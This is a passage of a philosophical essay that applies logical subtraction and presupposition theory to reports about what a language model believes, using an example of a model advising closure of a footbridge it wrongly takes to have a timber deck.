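When we subtract one content from another, there may be more than one candidate for what remains. The philosopher Robert Jaeger observed that several contents may each combine with the subtracted one to give back the original, whereas in arithmetic only one number added to 2 gives 5.

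| The deck is | "Timber and untreated" | "Timber" | "Untreated" | "If timber, then untreated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untreated timber | true | true | true | true |
| treated timber | false | true | false | false |
| untreated steel | false | false | true | true |
| treated steel | false | false | false | true |

Combining either of the last two columns with "timber" gives back "timber and untreated", because both columns are true in the first row and false in the second. The original doesn't determine a remainder's truth value in the last two rows, where the deck is steel, so a remainder could be true or false in each of them, which gives four candidates.

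James Hudson proposes choosing the weakest candidate, the one that is true in the most worlds. This is always an "if" statement. Let T be "the deck is timber" and C be "the bridge should close". Subtracting T from "T and C" then gives "if T then C". This is the logician's "if", so the statement is false only when T is true and C is false.

This remainder is too weak to help the colleague. Because the deck is steel, "if the deck is timber, the bridge should close" is automatically true, but so is "if the deck is timber, the bridge should stay open", and so is any other conditional that begins "if the deck is timber". If she credits the model with "if T then C", she must give the same credit to an adviser who recommended keeping the bridge open.

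### Subject matter and reasons

We need a remainder that doesn't depend on the assumption we removed. Yablo looks for one using David Lewis's theory of *subject matter*. A subject matter divides the possible worlds into groups whose members are alike in some respect. "How many stars there are" puts all the worlds with no stars in one group, those with one star in another, and so on. A statement is wholly about a subject matter if its truth value never varies within a group. "There are infinitely many stars" is wholly about how many stars there are, but "There are fewer stars than planets" isn't, because two worlds could have the same number of stars and different numbers of planets.

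Two subject matters are independent if every group in one overlaps every group in the other. In the four-world table from the start of the footbridge example, whether T is true is independent of whether R is true, because the table has a world for each of the four combinations. A natural proposal is that a remainder must be independent of the assumption in the same way.

Yablo shows that this requires too much in some cases and too little in others. At the start of a party, Bert says that some people have arrived but nobody he likes. He then realises that he hasn't checked the basement, and takes back the part about nobody he likes. That plainly leaves the claim that some people have arrived. But the two parts of his remark aren't independent. They can't both be false, because if nobody has arrived, then nobody he likes has arrived.

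In the other case, I tell you that your dog Rex barks too much, and then take back the claim that Rex barks too much. This leaves only the claim that Rex is your dog. "Your dog barks too much" would pass the test of independence, because you might have had a different dog. But I am surely no longer complaining about your dog. Given that your dog is Rex, your dog would bark too much because Rex does, and I have withdrawn that claim.

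So Yablo looks at the reasons why a statement is true or false. In *Semantic Arithmetic*, a consequence of the original is free of the assumption if it meets two conditions:

- if it is true, the reason it is true is compatible with the assumption being false;
- if it is false, the reason it is false is compatible with the assumption being true.

The remainder consists of all the consequences that are free in this sense, provided that adding the assumption back gives us the original. "The deck is untreated" is one such consequence. It is either true because nobody applied a preservative, which could also be the case with a steel deck, or false because somebody did, which could be the case with a timber deck.

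Now suppose the bridge has scarlet railings, and we try to subtract "the railings are red" from "the railings are scarlet". "If red, then scarlet" doesn't pass, because what makes it true is that the railings are scarlet, which they couldn't be without being red. "Slightly orange" also fails, since the shade that makes it true is itself a shade of red. Perhaps a few weak consequences pass, such as that the railings are not invisible, but adding those to "red" doesn't give us "scarlet", so there is no remainder. Yablo gives the same diagnosis of "red" minus "coloured", and of Wittgenstein's question about the arm. My intending my arm to go up may be independent of its going up, but the two together don't guarantee that I raised it.

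These conditions work less well when the assumption is false, as T is. "If T then C" is true of the actual bridge because the deck is steel, and that reason is compatible with T being false, so the conditions would again allow the useless remainder. In *Aboutness*, Yablo excludes it by counting the remainder as true only when "if T then C" is true for a reason compatible with T. The deck being steel is not such a reason, since it rules T out.

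The colleague may find a better reason why "if T then C" is true. Suppose R is true and the safety rules require the council to close any bridge with a rotting deck. These facts also make it true, and they are compatible with the deck being timber. If they count as the reason, she can credit the model with a correct view of how untreated timber bears on closure. If only facts about this deck count, nothing true is left of the model's argument. Yablo's theory doesn't settle which reasons count, because he takes the reasons for a statement's truth as given, just as Lewis took the similarity of possible worlds as given in his account of what would have happened if things had been different.

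*The Inaccuracy of Partial Truth in Yablovian If-Thenism* (2017) objects that Yablo's remainders tend to be too inexact, because they need to be sensitive to background conditions. The objection has some force here, since "Untreated timber means closing before winter" may be right for a busy bridge in a wet valley and wrong for one that two people cross each week. The colleague could specify more conditions, but the more she adds, the less clear it is that she is reporting what the model had in mind.

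Subtraction helps us avoid the mistake of assuming that evidence which makes a claim more probable also supports the part of the claim that goes beyond that evidence. A review of *Aboutness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of four coins in someone's pocket. If the first coin he takes out is copper, it becomes more probable that all four are copper, but the next coin is no more likely to be copper than before.

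Similarly, suppose the model's probability for R is 0.8 whatever the deck is made of, and a drawing of wooden boards raises its probability for T from 0.5 to 0.95. Its probability for "T and R" then rises from 0.40 to 0.76, although it has learned nothing about rot. A researcher who measured only "T and R" might think the model had become more confident about how timber behaves.

### Changing one line of the schedule

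Logical subtraction is an operation on contents, and we can't use it alone to determine what the model believes. But it suggests changing T to see which of the model's views change with it.

The researcher copies the officer's conversation up to the point just before the question at turn 80. In one copy she leaves the schedule unchanged. In another she replaces "untreated timber" with "steel", and makes the same change wherever the officer or the model later mentioned the timber deck. In a third she removes the entry and the word "timber". She keeps everything else the same, then collects many answers from each copy to estimate the model's probabilities for T, C and R.

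If the model's probabilities are coherent, then in every copy

P(C) = P(C given T) × P(T) + P(C given not-T) × P(not-T).

P(C given T) is how probable the model takes closure to be on the supposition that the deck is timber. Let this be 0.9, and let P(C given not-T) be 0.1, since a bridge without a timber deck might need to close for some other reason. These values are invented, like the rest of the figures in this example. If P(T) is 0.95 with the original schedule, then

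P(C) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

If P(T) is 0.02 in the copy that lists a steel deck, then

P(C) = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.116.

In the copy without the entry, the model has to rely on general information about footbridges. If that gives T a probability of 0.25, P(C) should be 0.30.

| What the schedule lists | P(T) | P(C) | P(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| untreated timber | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
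| no entry | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| steel | 0.02 | 0.116 | 0.80 |

P(R) should hardly change in the steel copy, because what one deck is made of is almost no evidence about how quickly untreated timber rots. The warning about rot will disappear because a steel deck doesn't rot, but this doesn't mean that the model has stopped believing R. If P(R) fell to 0.4, the researcher would have reason to suspect that the model had accepted R only to support its advice about this bridge, or that it had taken her general question about timber decks as a question about this bridge's deck.

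Between the first copy and the last, P(C) falls by 0.744 and P(T) by 0.93. The ratio, 0.8, is the difference between the two conditional probabilities, and it shows how much C depends on T. If these probabilities are the same in each copy, the researcher can calculate both from two copies and use the third as a check. If the model gave C a probability of 0.6 with the entry missing, when the formula predicts 0.30, something besides T would have changed.

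A second model might also treat the foundations as a reason to close the bridge, giving C a probability of 0.9 if the deck is timber and 0.85 if it isn't. With the original schedule, it would give C a probability of about 0.90, so its answer at turn 80 could be identical to the first model's. In the steel copy, its probability would still be about 0.85. The colleague could say that this model believes the bridge should close whatever the deck is made of, whereas she could say only that the first model believed the bridge should close because it took the deck to be timber.

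The conditional probabilities are also a better guide than the logician's "if". The probability of "if T then C" in the logician's sense is

1 − P(T) × (1 − P(C given T)),

which comes to 0.905 with the original schedule and 0.998 in the steel copy. That looks like a firm belief in both. But suppose that the model thinks it very unlikely, with a probability of 0.01, that a timber deck should be pink. Its probability for "if the deck is timber, we should paint it pink" is then 0.06 with the original schedule and 0.98 in the steel copy. The edit has made the model almost certain of the statement without changing its views about paint. The conditional probability is 0.01 throughout, so it shows what the model thinks follows from a timber deck, whether or not it thinks there is one.

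The colleague can therefore credit the model with two views that don't include its mistake. It is confident of R, and it thinks an untreated timber deck would be a strong reason for closure. Neither view changes when she corrects the schedule. She still can't tell from the test whether the model believed T or only accepted it for the task.

### When an edit changes more than one thing

The test assumes that the researcher can change T and hold everything else fixed. This can be difficult in a long document, because many passages may support one another. Suppose the dossier also contains an invoice for wood screws, an inspection note about damp grain and a letter complaining of slippery boards. If she changes only the schedule, the new entry conflicts with the rest of the dossier, and the model may reasonably reject the entry instead of T, which is the freedom Quine described.

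If P(T) falls only to 0.6, P(C) falls to 0.58, and a researcher who measured only C would think that it depended on T much less than it does. She can correct for this by measuring T as well and dividing the fall in P(C) by the fall in P(T). The result, 0.28 / 0.35, is again 0.8.

To bring P(T) close to zero, she has to change the other passages too, and some of them bear on C for other reasons. One is a letter complaining of slippery boards, which endanger pedestrians whether or not they rot. If she deletes the letter, P(C) will fall further, and she will wrongly attribute the whole fall to the deck's material. It would be better to rewrite the letter to complain of slippery steel plates. Ten such passages give 1,024 combinations of changed and unchanged ones, and she could test a random sample to see whether C always changes in step with T.

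Even then, the model may draw conclusions that she didn't intend. It might infer from a steel deck that the bridge is fairly new, and therefore that its foundations are sound. Its advice would then change partly because of what it inferred about the foundations. That is part of the effect she wants to measure if her question is what difference T makes to C, directly or indirectly. But if she wants to know whether the model's reason was rot, she has to state the age of the bridge in every copy.

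Careless edits can also make the model suspicious. If the schedule lists a steel deck and a letter describes a man sawing out a rotten board, the model may conclude that the dossier has been tampered with or that it is being tested. It may then become more cautious about everything and recommend closing the bridge until it has been inspected. P(C) would be high in the steel copy, as it was for the model that worried about the foundations, but for a different reason. As a control, the researcher could introduce an equally clumsy contradiction about something that doesn't matter, such as the colour of the railings. If that alone raises P(C) by 0.15, a similar part of P(C) in the steel copy may be due to the contradiction.

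The two conditional probabilities may also depend on the context. With the original dossier, the model interprets "suppose that the deck is timber" as referring to the old, untreated boards in the schedule. In the steel copy, it may interpret the same words as referring to a new deck of treated timber, and its probability for C given timber might then be 0.5 instead of 0.9. P(C) would not reveal the change, because when P(T) is 0.02, replacing 0.9 with 0.5 lowers P(C) only from 0.116 to 0.108. So she has to ask for the conditional probability directly and specify untreated boards.

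"Not timber" is also vague. In the original copy, the model might divide its remaining 5% equally between sound steel and badly corroded iron. If it gives closure a probability of 0.1 for the steel and 0.5 for the iron, P(C given not-T) is 0.3. In the steel copy, almost all of the probability is on sound steel, so P(C given not-T) is close to 0.1, even though the probability of closure for each metal is the same as before. Asking about each material by name would avoid this.

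The formula holds for any coherent set of probabilities in a single context, but using the same conditional values in two contexts requires a further assumption. Yamin and colleagues also found in their medical tasks that models don't always satisfy even the formula. The researcher should therefore ask for all the probabilities in every copy. If they satisfy the formula and the two conditional values stay the same, she can attribute the change in C to T. If the conditional values differ between copies, her edit has also changed how the model relates C to T, and the drop from 0.86 to 0.116 doesn't measure the effect of T alone.

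## Belief reports that contain a false presupposition

The researcher's probabilities describe the model's views in detail, but most people will hear those views reported in a single sentence. Suppose the engineer tells the officer's colleague, "The model believes that the timber deck will rot," when both of them know that the deck is steel. Can the report be true, and does making it commit the engineer to T? Linguists and philosophers have studied such reports for decades, but with human believers in mind, so applying their theories to the footbridge model is an extrapolation.

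### What a presupposition is

Stalnaker (1973) describes presuppositions as background assumptions that people may use without stating them, and sometimes without noticing, like the missing premise of an argument. Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* gives some tests for them. If someone says, "The timber deck will rot," a listener could interrupt with "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know it was timber." It would be strange to interrupt with "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know it would rot", because that is what the speaker was trying to tell the listener. Similarly, someone who hopes that the timber deck will rot isn't hoping that it is timber. The assumption also usually remains when the sentence is part of a longer one. "The timber deck won't rot" and "Maybe the timber deck will rot" both take for granted that the deck is timber.

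Linguists call this survival *projection*, and it has exceptions. Rothschild, in *Presupposition*, notes that "John stopped smoking" presupposes that John used to smoke, but "If John used to smoke, then John stopped smoking" doesn't presuppose this. Similarly, the engineer could say, "If the deck is timber, the timber deck will rot", without assuming T, because the "if" clause supplies it.

### Checking the clause against the model's beliefs

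With the verb "believes", however, the engineer's report seems to presuppose that the model believes T, which is a claim about the model, not the bridge. The idea goes back to Karttunen's *Presupposition and linguistic context* (1974). He asked which bodies of information would satisfy the presuppositions of a complex sentence's parts, instead of trying to calculate a list of presuppositions for the whole sentence. For a clause under "believes", the relevant information is what the believer believes.

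*Attitude verbs' local context* (Blumberg and Goldstein 2022) reviews the evidence for this view, and the footbridge case provides close parallels. "The model doesn't believe that the timber deck will rot" still suggests that the model takes the deck to be timber. "The model believes that the deck is timber, and it believes that the timber deck will rot" presupposes nothing, because the first half states the belief that the second half presupposes. "The model doubts that the deck is timber, but it believes that the timber deck will rot" sounds incoherent.

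In 1992 the linguist Irene Heim turned Karttunen's idea into a procedure. The speakers in a conversation have not ruled out certain possibilities, including possibilities about what the model believes. To interpret the report, they do the following for each one:

1. Take the set *B* of worlds compatible with what the model believes in that possibility.
2. Check that the clause's presupposition, here T, is true in every world in *B*. If it isn't, the clause has no truth value in some of those worlds, and the report is out of place.
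3. Remove from *B* every world in which the clause is false. If this removes nothing, the model believes the clause. If it removes something, anyone who accepts the report should rule the possibility out.

In the footbridge example's four-world table, the deck rots only in *w*1, where it is made of timber and untreated timber rots by winter. The engineer and her colleague might consider three possibilities about the model.

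| What the model may believe | *B* | Is T true throughout *B*? | Left after step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deck is timber, and untreated timber rots | *w*1 | yes | *w*1 | The report is true |
| The deck is timber, and untreated timber lasts | *w*2 | yes | nothing | The report is false |
| The deck may be timber or steel, and untreated timber rots | *w*1, *w*3 | no | not reached | The presupposition fails |

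The engineer and her colleague both know that the deck is steel, but this doesn't affect whether the report is true, because step 2 checks T only in the model's belief worlds. So if the model believes T and R, the report is true, and the engineer hasn't said or assumed anything false about the bridge. If her colleague hadn't heard about the model's mistake, she might say, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know the model thought it was timber", and then believe the engineer.

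Heim builds into the verb's meaning that we should look at *B*. The linguist Philippe Schlenker tries to derive such facts from truth conditions. His *local context* for a clause is, roughly, the strongest information we could add to the clause without affecting whether the whole sentence is true. If the model believes T, then "The model believes that the deck will rot" and "The model believes that the deck is timber and will rot" are either both true or both false, so we can add T. We can't add that the bridge is in Wales if the model has no opinion about where it is. For "believes", Schlenker's method gives the same result as Heim's.

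### Why the engineer may still hesitate

Blumberg and Goldstein mention a further inference that listeners tend to draw, which may explain why she is reluctant to make the report even if it is true. "Bill wants Ann to stop smoking" suggests that Ann did smoke, not only that Bill thinks so. Heim's explanation is that we usually assume a believer agrees with what the speakers take for granted. This can't be a general rule, because, as Bart Geurts observed, "Paul is not aware that Sue believes she has a cello" doesn't lead us to conclude that Sue has a cello.

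If Heim's explanation is right for the simple cases, the inference should not arise between the engineer and her colleague, because they both know that T is false. Somebody who overheard them might still conclude that the bridge has a timber deck. This gives the engineer a good reason to choose her words carefully, but it doesn't make her report false.

A language model that reads the report might draw the same inference. For *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) built about 8,500 sentence pairs to test projection. One pairs "Sarah believes her friend is upstairs" with "Sarah has a friend", and the second sentence is labelled as following from the first. They trained four small models on similar examples, and the models' answers broadly matched human judgments but seemed to rest on shallow patterns. The models had about a billion parameters or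 fewer, so we can learn little from them about current assistants. But anyone who uses a model to summarise reports about another model's beliefs should check that it hasn't turned "believes that the timber deck will rot" into a fact about the deck.

### Whose description is it?

So far, "the timber deck" has been the model's description of the deck, but in other reports the description is the speaker's. Blumberg (2023), in *Attitudes, Presuppositions, and the Binding Theory*, gives the example "Sue thinks her idiot boyfriend is a genius." The speaker thinks he is an idiot, but Sue doesn't. Philosophers call a reading of a report *de dicto* when the description is part of how the believer sees things, and *de re* when the speaker uses it to pick out what the belief is about.

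On the de re reading of the engineer's report, she herself describes the deck as timber, so she can't sincerely mean it that way. But she can use a de re report with a correct description, such as "The model believes that the steel deck will rot." This is true, but a listener might conclude that the model thinks steel rots. "The model believes that the deck will rot" is better, since she and the model agree that there is a deck.

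Romoli and Sudo's *De Re/De Dicto Ambiguity and Presupposition Projection* compares three theories of how one sentence can have both readings. On the scope theory, we interpret a de re description outside the part of the sentence that "believes" governs. On the intensional variable theory, each description contains a hidden element that determines whether we interpret it relative to the actual world or the believer's worlds. On the presupposition theory, the readings differ in where the description's presupposition projects. Romoli and Sudo find that all three can describe the data, but they prefer the presupposition theory and argue that the hidden elements allow too many readings.

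But speakers can't always supply a presupposition from their own knowledge. In an example from Blumberg, Sue will come to a party but Bill is sure that she won't. We can't then say, "He is sure that only Sue will come." The *binding theory* wrongly predicts that we could say this to mean that Bill expects nobody else to come either, because the theory allows facts stated elsewhere in the discourse to satisfy a presupposition.

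Words like "also" and "too" are more flexible. If John says on the phone that he is in bed, Mary can answer, "My parents think I am also in bed", even if her parents don't know she is talking to John. Similarly, if the colleague says that the Mill Lane bridge should close, the engineer can reply, "The model thinks this one should close too", although the model has no information about Mill Lane.

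### "Knows", "since" and "which is timber"

Other ways of reporting the model's reasoning distribute the commitment to T differently.

"Know" is a *factive* verb, meaning that it presupposes the truth of the clause that follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists factives among the expressions that trigger presuppositions. If the engineer says, "The model knows that the timber deck will rot", she commits herself to the deck's being timber and to its rotting. "The model doesn't know that the timber deck will rot" still suggests that the deck will rot and that the model has failed to notice. Roberts and Simons (2023), in *Preconditions and Projection*, argue that factives carry no such presupposition as part of their meaning, and that we can predict the commitment from the verb's detailed meaning together with pragmatic principles. The engineer should avoid the verb on either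 account.

The position of a "since" clause affects whose reason it seems to give. In "The model believes that, since the deck is timber, the bridge should close", the reason is most naturally read as the model's. This report requires the model to believe T and treat it as a reason for C, but the engineer can make the report without believing T herself. If she says, "The model believes that the bridge should close, since the deck is timber", she may seem to be giving her own explanation of why the model believes this, and on that reading she commits herself to T.

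An *appositive* is an added comment, such as "which is timber" in "The model believes that the deck, which is timber, will rot." We would usually attribute this comment to the engineer. The main claim could still be true, since the model does believe that the deck will rot, but the engineer would have added a falsehood of her own. With "the timber deck", we would normally attribute the commitment to the model instead. In a later talk, *Presuppositions*, Karttunen complained that linguists had wrongly treated many different presupposition triggers, including appositives, as one kind, and the footbridge sentences support him.

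| Report | Must the model believe T? | Is the speaker committed to T? |
|---|---|---|
| The model believes that the timber deck will rot (de dicto) | yes | no |
| The model believes that the timber deck will rot (de re) | no | yes |
| The model knows that the timber deck will rot | yes | yes |
| The model believes that, since the deck is timber, the bridge should close | yes | usually not |
| The model believes that the bridge should close, since the deck is timber (speaker's explanation) | no | yes |
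| The model believes that the deck, which is timber, will rot | no | usually |

### Accepting T without believing it

The harder case is a model that accepts T to help the officer, but gives it a probability of only 0.6 when the researcher asks. Its belief worlds include some with a steel deck, as in the last row of the table for Heim's procedure, so the standard theory predicts that the report's presupposition fails. The denial, "The model doesn't believe that the timber deck will rot", also presupposes that the model believes T, so its presupposition fails too. The engineer therefore can't use either the report or its denial to describe the model's attitude.

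We could relax the requirement that T be true in every belief world. Hegarty (2011), in *Two Types of Belief Report*, proposes that "is sure that" concerns all of a person's belief worlds, but "believes that" concerns only most of them, typically around 75%. If we read these proportions as probabilities, a model that gives T a probability of 0.87 believes T even though it isn't certain. Suppose it also gives R a probability of 0.8, independently of T. The probability of "T and R" is then 0.87 × 0.8, or about 0.70, so the model would believe T and believe R without believing "T and R". Following Heim's procedure, we could avoid this by checking T first and then asking how probable R is among only the worlds where T is true. That probability is 0.8, so the report passes. But a model that gives T a probability of 0.6 fails the check on T, and lowering the threshold to include it would make "believes"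 very weak.

Another repair is to replace "believes" with "accepts". Let *A* be the set of worlds compatible with what the model accepts for the task. Here *A* contains only *w*1, so the timber deck rots in every world in *A*. If "accepts" works like "believes" but with *A* in place of *B*, Schlenker's method predicts that "The model accepts that the timber deck will rot" requires only that the model accept T.

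Blumberg and Goldstein show that his method gives a result of this kind for "imagines", and for "wants" on a simple analysis of that verb. On the rival view, these verbs require the person to believe the presupposition. There is evidence for both views. If Bill is certain that Ann never smoked, it sounds incoherent to say that he is imagining that she stopped, which is surprising if his beliefs don't matter. But Bill can imagine that he owns a cello and imagine playing his cello in an orchestra, without believing that he owns one.

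Each side has a reply to the other's example. Defenders of the belief requirement say the first half of the cello sentence draws our attention to possibilities in which Bill owns a cello, and we interpret the second half with those in mind. Defenders of Schlenker can say that listeners strengthen the presupposition to cover what Bill believes as well as what he imagines, but they would have to make this strengthening compulsory. Blumberg and Goldstein don't choose between the theories, though they think the belief requirement explains the data more easily. The engineer can avoid the dispute by stating the assumption first: "The model is assuming that the deck is timber, and it is assuming that the timber deck will rot."

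We could keep "believes" and still check the clause against what the model accepts by replacing *B* with *A* throughout. The report would then be true, but it would be equally true of an actor who is only playing an adviser. A more careful version would check the presupposition against *A* and the rest of the clause against *B*. The model accepts T, so the report passes the presupposition check. If *B* contains *w*1 and *w*3, its only timber world is *w*1, where the deck rots, so the report is true.

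This version has trouble with a model that privately believes the deck is steel but goes along with the officer. Its *B* contains no timber worlds, so it would count as believing both that the timber deck will rot and that the timber deck will last forever. We could prevent this by requiring at least one timber world in *B*. But whenever the model accepts T, that would still allow "The model doubts that the deck is timber, but it believes that the timber deck will rot", which sounds bad. Perhaps speakers would tolerate the sentence after a long discussion of what the dossier implies, but somebody would have to collect their judgments to find out.

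Moving T into an "if" clause is safer. "The model believes that if the deck is timber, it will rot" doesn't presuppose T and is true of the undecided model. For a model that is sure the deck is steel, the conditional probability from the edited schedules is a better guide.

### When a false presupposition does little harm

Yablo thinks that false presuppositions are often harmless. He calls a presupposition failure *catastrophic* if it prevents a sentence from making a claim that we can assess as true or false. "The King of France is bald" seems to fail in this way, because there is no such king. But if someone points to an empty chair and says, "The King of France is sitting in this chair", most people think her claim is false. A sentence can also seem true despite a false presupposition. "The man with the martini is a philosopher" can seem true even if the man is drinking water, provided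 everyone knows which man the speaker means.

To explain this, we need to know what a speaker claims beyond what she presupposes. Yablo rejects the idea that she is talking only about worlds in which the presupposition is true, because then she would be saying nothing about ours. He also rejects imagining that the presupposition is true and asking what would follow. Even if the empty chair is the long-lost French throne, so that the king of France would be sitting in it if he existed, we are no more willing to agree that he is sitting there.

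He looks instead for a missing premise:

- That man is the one drinking a martini.
- *Missing premise*
- So the man drinking a martini is a philosopher.

We need the premise that the man is a philosopher, which can be true whatever is in his glass. Such a premise must follow from the original sentence and be free of the presupposition in the sense explained for logical subtraction, so that the reason it is true or false doesn't depend on the presupposition.

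This gives a good result for "The timber deck is slippery." The missing premise is that this deck is slippery, and wet leaves could make a steel deck slippery as well as a timber one. So if the officer, who still thinks the deck is timber, says, "The model believes that the timber deck is slippery", her colleague can treat "the timber deck" as a wrong label for the right deck and accept the report.

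The method is less helpful with "The timber deck will rot." Given that the deck is untreated timber, R would be enough to conclude that it will rot. But R is too strong to be the missing premise, because one rotting deck doesn't imply that untreated timber decks in general rot. So by Yablo's conditions, the sentence doesn't normally contain a claim about R that we can rescue.

However, R does follow from the sentence if the engineer and her colleague also take it for granted that this deck is typical untreated timber, which will rot only if such decks generally do. R is also free of T, because whether untreated timber rots by winter depends on things like damp and fungi, not on what this deck is made of. In that conversation, R could be what the sentence adds. So whether we can recover R depends on the reporting situation as well as the words.

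The engineer's de dicto report presupposes only that the model believes T, so if the model does believe T, the presupposition is met. It fails when the model merely accepts T, and this is where Yablo's method applies. Beyond the model's believing T, the report requires something like the belief that the deck will rot if it is timber. The undecided model has this belief, so an extension of Yablo's account might count the report as true. However, it still sounds wrong to say that the model doubts T but believes that the timber deck will rot, which suggests that ordinary speakers don't count such reports as true.

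### An engineer who never existed

T is a mistake about a real deck, but a dossier can also be wrong about whether a person exists. Suppose a clerk misread two signatures as one, so the dossier mentions a nonexistent engineering consultant called Hallam. The model writes, "Hallam tested the foundations in May", and the engineer reports, "The model believes that Hallam tested the foundations."

She can't mean this de re, because there is nobody for the belief to be about. It is also hard to say what the model believes. On a view that goes back to John Stuart Mill, a name contributes only its bearer to the content of a sentence, so a name without a bearer contributes nothing. Yet many belief reports containing such names seem true. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier posited a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. The planet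 became known as Vulcan. It doesn't exist, but it still seems true that Le Verrier believed Vulcan was closer to the Sun than Mercury.

Yalcin summarises what some philosophers have said about "Vulcan doesn't exist". Kripke tentatively suggested that such a sentence may express no proposition but still be a way of denying that there are true propositions of a certain form. Stalnaker thinks the sentence is true because nothing that exists is Vulcan. These proposals explain how we can deny that Vulcan exists, but we also need to say what Le Verrier believed.

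One option is to replace the name with a description, such as "the planet that disturbs Mercury from inside its orbit" for Vulcan. All of Le Verrier's belief worlds contain such a planet, and Heim's procedure checks presuppositions in those worlds, so the presupposition that Vulcan exists comes out true. Kripke objected to replacing names with descriptions because people can use a name correctly while being wrong about its bearer. That objection has less force for Hallam, because all the model's information about him comes from the dossier. "The consulting engineer whom the dossier calls Hallam" is therefore a plausible guess at what the model means by the name.

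A belief report that uses "about" can still be true when the thing it mentions doesn't exist. Yablo (2020) discusses Kripke's remark that "about Holmes" has a special use, and compares it with phrases such as "fascination with aliens". Someone can be fascinated with aliens whether or not there are any. So the engineer can truthfully say that the model has several beliefs about Hallam, just as Le Verrier had beliefs about Vulcan.

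Some of the model's claims about Hallam are also plainly false. *Presupposition and Empty Names* contrasts "The King of France is bald" with "My friend went for a drive last week with the King of France." We can reject the second sentence without considering whether France has a king. Similarly, if the site log shows that nobody tested the foundations in May, we can reject the model's sentence for a reason that would apply even if Hallam existed. We have no similar way to check "Hallam was a careful man."

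A sentence about Hallam can even convey something true. *Conversational Exculpature* discusses the remark that Ellen wore the same type of hat as Sherlock Holmes. If we subtract the assumption that Holmes wears a deerstalker, we learn that Ellen wore a deerstalker. Similarly, if Hallam specifies galvanised railings in the dossier, the model can tell the officer that the railings are galvanised by writing that they are the type Hallam specified.

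### Two believers and one missing engineer

Reports can also connect the beliefs of different people. The philosopher Peter Geach imagined a village where people wrongly blame a witch for their troubles. Hob thinks that a witch has blighted Bob's mare, and Nob wonders whether she killed Cob's sow. This report seems to mean that the two men are thinking about the same witch, which Geach called *intentional identity*, and it seems that it could be true even though there are no witches.

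The word "she" is difficult to explain. If "a witch" belongs only to Hob's belief, it can't explain what "she" means in a report about Nob. If we move it outside both beliefs, the report implies that there is a witch. In a simpler case from Blumberg, with only one believer, Bill wrongly thinks that someone robbed him and wishes that the person who robbed him had never robbed anyone. The binding theory explains Bill's wish by letting it depend on his belief, but that doesn't help with Geach's sentence, because Nob's thoughts need not depend on Hob's.

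Philosophers have tried several explanations:

- **A description.** Perhaps "she" means "the witch who blighted Bob's mare". But Nob may never have heard of the mare.
- **A mythical object.** Nathan Salmon holds that a mistaken theory creates an abstract object, a mythical witch, and that both men have beliefs about it. This gives them something to share, but we have to accept that mistakes bring such objects into existence.
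- **A common source.** Perhaps the two thoughts are about the same witch because they come from the same rumour. This needs no witch of any kind, but we have to say which connections are close enough.
- **Pretence.** Perhaps the speaker talks as if there were a witch in order to describe the two men. We still need to know what has to be true of them for the pretence to be appropriate.

These accounts mostly agree about two copies of the officer's conversation. Suppose one copy believes that Hallam tested the foundations, and the other suspects that he invented the results. Both have the same dossier, so they can share a description of him, and his name has the same source in both. On Salmon's view, the clerk's mistake may have created a mythical engineer that both copies can think about.

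Suppose that neither conversation contains the dossier. The researcher asks in each who designed the bridge, and both times the model names Hallam, an engineer who never existed. Both answers come from the same weights, but this common cause doesn't settle whether they are about the same Hallam. If the training data included a false story about him, the case is like the village rumour. If the weights only make "Hallam" a likely surname for an engineer, the case is more like two novelists who happen to choose the same name. Asking for more details may not help, because the same weights could produce matching details about his career without any such story. The researcher would do better to search the training data for the story.

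## Belief reports that rely on the reporter's own information

The clerk's mistake left the model with beliefs about an engineer who doesn't exist. People also report beliefs about real things the believer has never heard of. Blumberg and Lederman imagine Pete, an expert in teaching tennis, who believes that every six-year-old can learn to play in ten lessons. He has never heard of Ann, who is six. Her aunt Jane wants Ann's father, Jim, to sign Ann up for lessons, so she tells him, "Pete believes Ann can learn to play tennis in ten lessons."

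This sounds fine, and Jane doesn't seem to be joking or exaggerating. But Pete has no opinion about Ann in particular. Similarly, the engineer says the model thinks the Mill Lane deck will rot by winter. The model believes R, that untreated timber decks rot by winter, but only the engineer and her listener know that Mill Lane has an untreated timber deck. Blumberg and Lederman call these reports *revisionist*, because the speaker revises the believer's beliefs using information the believer may lack, and then reports the result.

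They suggest we use revisionist reports as shorthand for what someone is disposed to believe. Jane is telling Jim roughly what Pete would think if he joined their conversation and knew what they know. We can report desires this way too. If a music professor asks all the doctors in a dark hall to clap on the third beat, we can tell a doctor who wasn't listening that he wants her to clap, even if he doesn't know she is there.

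But if Pete only dreamed that every six-year-old could learn tennis, we can't say he dreamed that Ann could. Revision doesn't seem to work with "suppose" either. If the officer asks the model to suppose that untreated timber decks rot by winter, it would be odd to say the model is supposing that the Mill Lane deck will rot. Blumberg and Lederman connect this with the purpose of the shorthand. We naturally extend talk about beliefs to what someone is disposed to believe, but it is less natural to extend talk about a conscious episode to other episodes they are disposed to have.

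### Adding a fact to the model's beliefs

Blumberg and Lederman's first account adds some further information, *q*, to *B*, the set of belief worlds in Hintikka's rule:

"*S* believes *P*" is true relative to *q* if and only if (*B* ∩ *q*) ⊆ *p*.

So we keep only the worlds in *B* where *q* is true, and check whether *p* is true in all of them. If *q* rules out no worlds in *B*, this is the same as Hintikka's rule. Four kinds of world matter for Mill Lane.

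| World | The Mill Lane deck | Untreated timber decks | Does the Mill Lane deck rot by winter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*1 | untreated timber | rot by winter | yes |
| *v*2 | untreated timber | last longer | no |
| *v*3 | steel | rot by winter | no |
| *v*4 | steel | last longer | no |

The model believes R and has no information about Mill Lane, so *B* contains *v*1 and *v*3. The deck doesn't rot in *v*3, so by Hintikka's rule the model doesn't believe that it will rot. Let *q* be the claim that the deck is untreated timber, which is true in *v*1 and *v*2. Within *B*, *q* is true only in *v*1, where the deck rots, so the engineer's report is true relative to *q*.

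The table simplifies the model's ignorance by treating the model as merely undecided about the deck. Blumberg and Lederman represent Pete's ignorance of Ann by letting her exist in some of his belief worlds and not in others, but they aren't fully satisfied with that either.

### Whether the speakers have to be right

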